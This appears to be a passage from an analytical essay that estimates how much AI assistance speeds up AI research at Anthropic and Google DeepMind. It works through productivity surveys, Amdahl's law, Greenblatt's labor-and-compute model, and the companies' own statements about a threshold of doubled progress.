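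The gap is narrower on average. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported average time savings of 3% and ruled out effects larger than 1% on pay and hours.

This doesn't show that the workers were wrong about the time they saved. Almost 98% of chatbot users said that AI had not affected their pay, which matches the records. Higher output may benefit the employer, or it may not bring in more money. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, some of which existed only because of AI. Reviewing AI output and checking that its use followed the rules made up 35% of the new AI-related work people described, so some of the saved time may have gone into supervising AI. Humlum and Vestergaard think workers may also overestimate their gains, but doubt that this is the whole explanation. Their data end in December 2024, before coding agents were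 common.

Executives' answers show a similar gap. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 financial executives in the US around the end of 2025. When asked directly how much AI had raised output per worker that year, executives at small firms gave an average of 1.67% and those at large firms 2.10%. They also estimated AI's effects on revenue and on the number of employees. Subtracting the effect on employees from the effect on revenue gives a gain in revenue per worker of only 0.6%, about a third of what they had stated.

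Both figures come from the executives' own answers, so comparing them can show whether the answers are consistent, but not whether they match the firms' accounts. The answers were also coarse. Baslandze and colleagues counted "1 to 5%" as 3%, so an average of 2% could mean that two-thirds of firms chose that option and the rest reported no change. The researchers think the gap probably reflects a delay before better work brings in more revenue. They note that the stated gains for 2025 are close to the revenue gains executives expected for 2026, but those expectations come from the same executives and could be too optimistic. Actual revenue and staffing figures for 2026 would be a better test.

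*Vibe Coding* describes a customer-service organization that announced in February 2024 that AI was doing the work of 700 full-time employees, a company-level version of the copies estimate. Over the next 15 months, the organization retreated from the claim, citing lower quality, and began hiring people again.

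## From one person's multiplier to the pace of AI research

Workers can gain a lot from AI while their employer's results barely change. In an AI company, each researcher's output can rise much more than the pace at which the company's models improve. The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI development as a whole. In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic put it below 2x for Mythos Preview, although its staff reported a 4x gain.

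Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Only acceleration from AI counts, so a speedup from hiring more people or buying more computers would not. Anthropic wants to notice the early stage of a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.

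### Why faster staff don't bring equally fast progress

Researchers test an idea for a better model by training models with it, which takes a lot of computing power, or compute. AI may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run. If staff think of four times as many experiments but the company has the same number of computers, most of the extra experiments have to wait.

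Amdahl's law describes how such steps limit the total gain. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with several processors. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, four for the staff's work and six for running experiments. If AI makes the staff four times as fast, their part takes one week and the project takes seven. The speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 4) ≈ 1.43x. Even infinitely fast staff couldn't finish in less than six weeks, so the speed-up can't exceed 1.67x.

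This is too pessimistic if people can change how they work. Faster staff could check their code more carefully before a long run, or design smaller experiments that answer the same question. But it is too optimistic if AI speeds up only some of the staff's work. Kwa quotes Anthropic's statement from April that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

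Progress also gets harder as researchers use up the easy improvements. Suppose each doubling of a model's efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. A team that needed one year for the last doubling would need two years for the next. If AI doubles the team's research rate, the next doubling takes one year again. The trend shows no acceleration, even though the doubling would have taken twice as long without AI.

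### Greenblatt's model

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimates how the speed of a company's staff and its compute for experiments combine:

research rate = serial multiplier^0.55 × compute^0.45

Both inputs are relative to the situation without AI. The exponents add up to 1, so if staff worked four times as fast and also had four times the compute, research would go four times as fast. If only the staff sped up, research would go 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14 times as fast.

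Research is not the only source of progress. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to using more compute for training runs, which faster staff do not change:

progress multiplier = 2/3 × research rate + 1/3

A 4x serial multiplier raises the research rate to about 2.14x and overall progress to 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 ≈ 1.76x. (Greenblatt rounds these to 2.15x and 1.75x.) Doubling overall progress would require a research rate of 2.5x, and therefore a serial multiplier of 2.5^(1/0.55) ≈ 5.3x.

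Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible. The choice makes a large difference:

| Exponent for labor | Research rate at 4x | Progress multiplier at 4x | Serial multiplier needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52x | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.14x | 1.76x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.64x | 2.09x | 3.7x |

A true serial multiplier of 4x would already put Anthropic over its threshold at 0.7, but would leave it far short at 0.3.

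The next table applies the model to the other estimates of how much AI helps Anthropic's staff. It uses the central exponent of 0.55 and converts copies to speed with λ = 0.7.

| Estimate | Serial multiplier | Research rate | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.55x | 1.27x | 1.18x |
| Kwa's guess from the amount of code | 2.5x | 1.66x | 1.44x |
| Staff poll, read as four copies | 2.64x | 1.71x | 1.47x |
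| Staff poll, read as 4x speed | 4x | 2.14x | 1.76x |

So a company whose staff each match four copies of themselves would advance about 1.5 times as fast. Every row is below 2x, which supports Anthropic's conclusion about its threshold even if the poll was accurate.

Kwa uses the same exponents but considers only the research rate, not larger training runs. Doubling that rate takes a serial multiplier of 2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5x rather than 5.3x. In July 2026, Kwa thought Anthropic could reach this level in the next year or so. It is not entirely clear which figure applies to the threshold, because Anthropic's policy concerns the pace of AI progress, but its September system card also refers to "the pace of progress on AI R&D", which could mean research alone.

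The model treats compute for experiments as unchanged, although AI assistance uses compute too. 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, cites a post by Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps develop its own successors. According to Jain, teams that refine the company's models had begun asking for a quota to use its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, rather than for chips. If agents took 30% of the compute that would otherwise run experiments, the research rate at 4x would fall from 2.14x to 4^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 ≈ 1.83x, and the progress multiplier from 1.76x to 1.55x.

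### Anthropic's factor of ten

Anthropic also gave a much more demanding estimate in the April card, writing that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or around 40x. Greenblatt was very skeptical of this. In the Redwood Research model, a 40x serial multiplier makes research 7.6 times as fast and overall progress 5.4 times as fast.

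For 40x to produce only a doubling, the exponent for labor, a, would have to satisfy:

2/3 × 40^a + 1/3 = 2

This gives 40^a = 2.5, so a = ln 2.5 ÷ ln 40 ≈ 0.25. If all progress depended on research effort, 40^a would only have to equal 2, and a would be about 0.19. Both values are below the range Greenblatt considers plausible.

But Anthropic's estimate doesn't have to imply such a low exponent. One alternative is that fast staff are a poor substitute for compute. Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. With compute held constant and S as the serial multiplier, the general version is:

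research rate = [0.55 × S^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.45]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ ≈ 0.55, a 40x serial multiplier makes research 2.5 times as fast and doubles the pace of overall progress, as Anthropic estimated. A 4x multiplier makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. At σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law and limits research to 1 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 2.2 times its original speed. Overall progress would then stay below about 1.8x, so no gain in staff speed could reach the threshold. Greenblatt thinks the true relationship is closer to σ = 1, but trusts the simple formula only for changes of less than about 30x, which excludes a gain of 40x.

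Anthropic may also have meant 40 copies rather than a serial multiplier. In that case, the serial equivalent at λ = 0.7 is about 13x, and the exponent for labor only has to be 0.35, which is inside Greenblatt's range. The requirement could instead be higher if staff were reporting a new-task multiplier. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that their 4x comes from AI doing 14% of the week's work 22 times as fast. To raise the new-task multiplier to 40x in the same way, AI would have to do that 14% about 280 times as fast. The value multiplier would then be only 2.2x, and the model would put overall progress at about 1.36x, so even a tenfold increase in the poll's result wouldn't be enough.

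Greenblatt says it would be "fair enough" if Anthropic meant that progress might double once a vague survey gives an answer of 40x, but asks the company to make that clear. Anthropic says it used its best estimates of how progress responds to researchers' output, but Kwa notes that the method is not public. Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to write up its model or let outsiders review it privately, because the model seems to differ a lot from published ones and to produce less concern.

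A published model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, falls between the two. As Greenblatt understands it, doubling progress in that model would require a serial multiplier of around 8x. Greenblatt's own model simplifies it and uses somewhat different constants. In Greenblatt's model, lowering the exponent for labor from 0.55 to 0.44 alone raises the requirement from 5.3x to 8x.

The share of progress that comes from research has a similar effect. At an exponent of 0.55, the requirement is 3.5x if all progress comes from research, 5.3x if two-thirds does, and 7.4x if half does. So the difference between Greenblatt's figure and the AI Futures Project's is well within the uncertainty of the constants. Getting to 40x requires either several unfavorable assumptions at once or a different definition of uplift.

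### Which pace has to double

A progress multiplier needs a baseline. In April, Anthropic described its threshold as a model's contribution to the pace of development. Its August 2026 risk report, which Zvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a comparison with the past, referring to a doubling "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates".

These baselines give different results if progress is becoming harder. Suppose a company's models used to improve by ten points a year on some scale. With AI they still do, but without it they would now improve by only six. The progress multiplier is 1.67x compared with the present without AI, and 1x compared with the past. If the rate without AI fell to four points while the actual rate stayed at ten, the first multiplier would rise to 2.5x, but the trend would still look steady.

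Anthropic's description suggests that something like this may be happening. In its September card, Anthropic says that internal use of recent models has been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress", without clear signs of a dramatic acceleration beyond that rate. Zvi finds it hard to believe that AI isn't already substantially accelerating progress. He considers the growing difficulty of research as an explanation but calls it "a stretch". Outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic has not published an estimate of how fast it would be advancing without AI.

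Growth in compute causes the opposite problem. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which alone raises the research rate by a factor of 3^0.45 ≈ 1.6 a year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while the serial multiplier reached 3.52x, the research rate would be 8^0.45 × 3.52^0.55 ≈ 5.1 times as high. Research could therefore be going five times as fast when AI assistance first contributes a factor of two, although some of the extra effort would go into overcoming harder problems. For this reason, Kwa finds the situation alarming even with a progress multiplier still below 2x.

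Anthropic treats the threshold as a possible early warning rather than proof of danger. According to the passage Zvi quotes, the company worries most about a feedback loop that produces the equivalent of a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold scale-up within a year. A doubling is tiny by comparison, so reaching the threshold could leave time to react, but only if the company can detect the doubling soon after it happens.

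### Direct estimates of the pace

Some company leaders have estimated the progress multiplier without starting from individual productivity. The most specific estimate is Amodei's from February 2026, that coding models give a total speed-up of 15–20%. That speed-up corresponds to a serial multiplier of 1.4x to 1.6x in Greenblatt's model. At about the same time, Anthropic's staff reported a median gain of 2x, which would give 1.31x progress.

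Greenblatt's essay *My picture of the present in AI* reaches nearly the same result as Amodei from the other direction. It puts the serial speed-up in engineering at 1.6x and overall progress at 1.15x or 1.2x. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of the relevant labor, labor is only one input to research, and research is only one source of progress. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Greenblatt's guesses draw partly on conversations with Anthropic's employees.

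Anthropic also looks for acceleration in its models' test scores. It combines many benchmarks into a single index and compares the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. In April, the index was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two periods. A reader could easily conclude that the company had crossed its threshold.

Anthropic argued that people, not AI, had caused the jump. It interviewed the staff behind the main advances, who said the models of the time had not helped significantly. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the advances are secret. It also argued that any acceleration before Mythos Preview came from older models, so it would not be evidence of what Mythos Preview could do. Greenblatt considers this backward, because if weaker models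 had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause more.

Later scores partly support Anthropic's explanation. By September, newer models were still improving at about the old rate, but from a higher level. The company concluded that Mythos Preview had raised the trend once rather than made it permanently steeper. If AI had caused the jump, one would expect better models to speed up progress further.

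But the index is too imprecise to show a recent change. Mythos 5.1 scored 162 points, with a confidence interval of 158 to 169, and the earlier Opus 5 scored 161. Zvi equates 1.5 points with about a month of progress, so the interval covers roughly seven months. In April, Anthropic also said that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

Anthropic has become less confident in its conclusion but has not changed it. In July, in its system card for Opus 5, it reported no dramatic acceleration from AI in either the index or its internal measures. The August risk report put AI's effect on the company's research at less than a doubling. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it also described signs of acceleration. Anthropic was less sure than before because its most concrete tests no longer detected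 improvements in its models. In the September card, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling, but warned that the indicators lag and would have difficulty detecting a very recent change.

Some evidence concerns whether models can replace researchers, which is the other way to cross the threshold. Anthropic developed a test called CoBench, which gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date. The model has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%. In the August report, according to Zvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and an unreleased model called Model 2 62.8%. Finding the cause of a known fault is a fairly well-defined task, so these scores probably measure engineering ability more than the ability to choose what to research. A company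 could also double its pace well before any model reached 85%.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. That percentage is a poor measure of time saved, since a change that needs one sentence of guidance counts the same as one that needs a day's work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by 凤凰网, describes AI agents as highly efficient assistants whose code changes a person must review before submission.

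Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave a different impression the same week in a round-table discussion about Argon. He said that AI development inside the company was accelerating and that researchers and models were now building the next version together. He cited the Flash models that Google had released before Gemini 4 as evidence. Both accounts could be true if the acceleration was too recent or too small to appear in the index. They also had different purposes, since a safety report is meant to assess risk and a discussion of a new product helps promote it.

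At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, went further in an interview with the Financial Times. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, according to a summary of the interview in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four of the models between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

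The four models released in five weeks offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, and Google could have developed them in parallel, so they do not amount to four successive advances. Kavukcuoglu also gave no multiplier. AI could be a major factor in the recent gains with a multiplier of 1.3x, which might be hard to see in a capability index, or 2x, which would contradict the October report unless a great deal had changed in six weeks.
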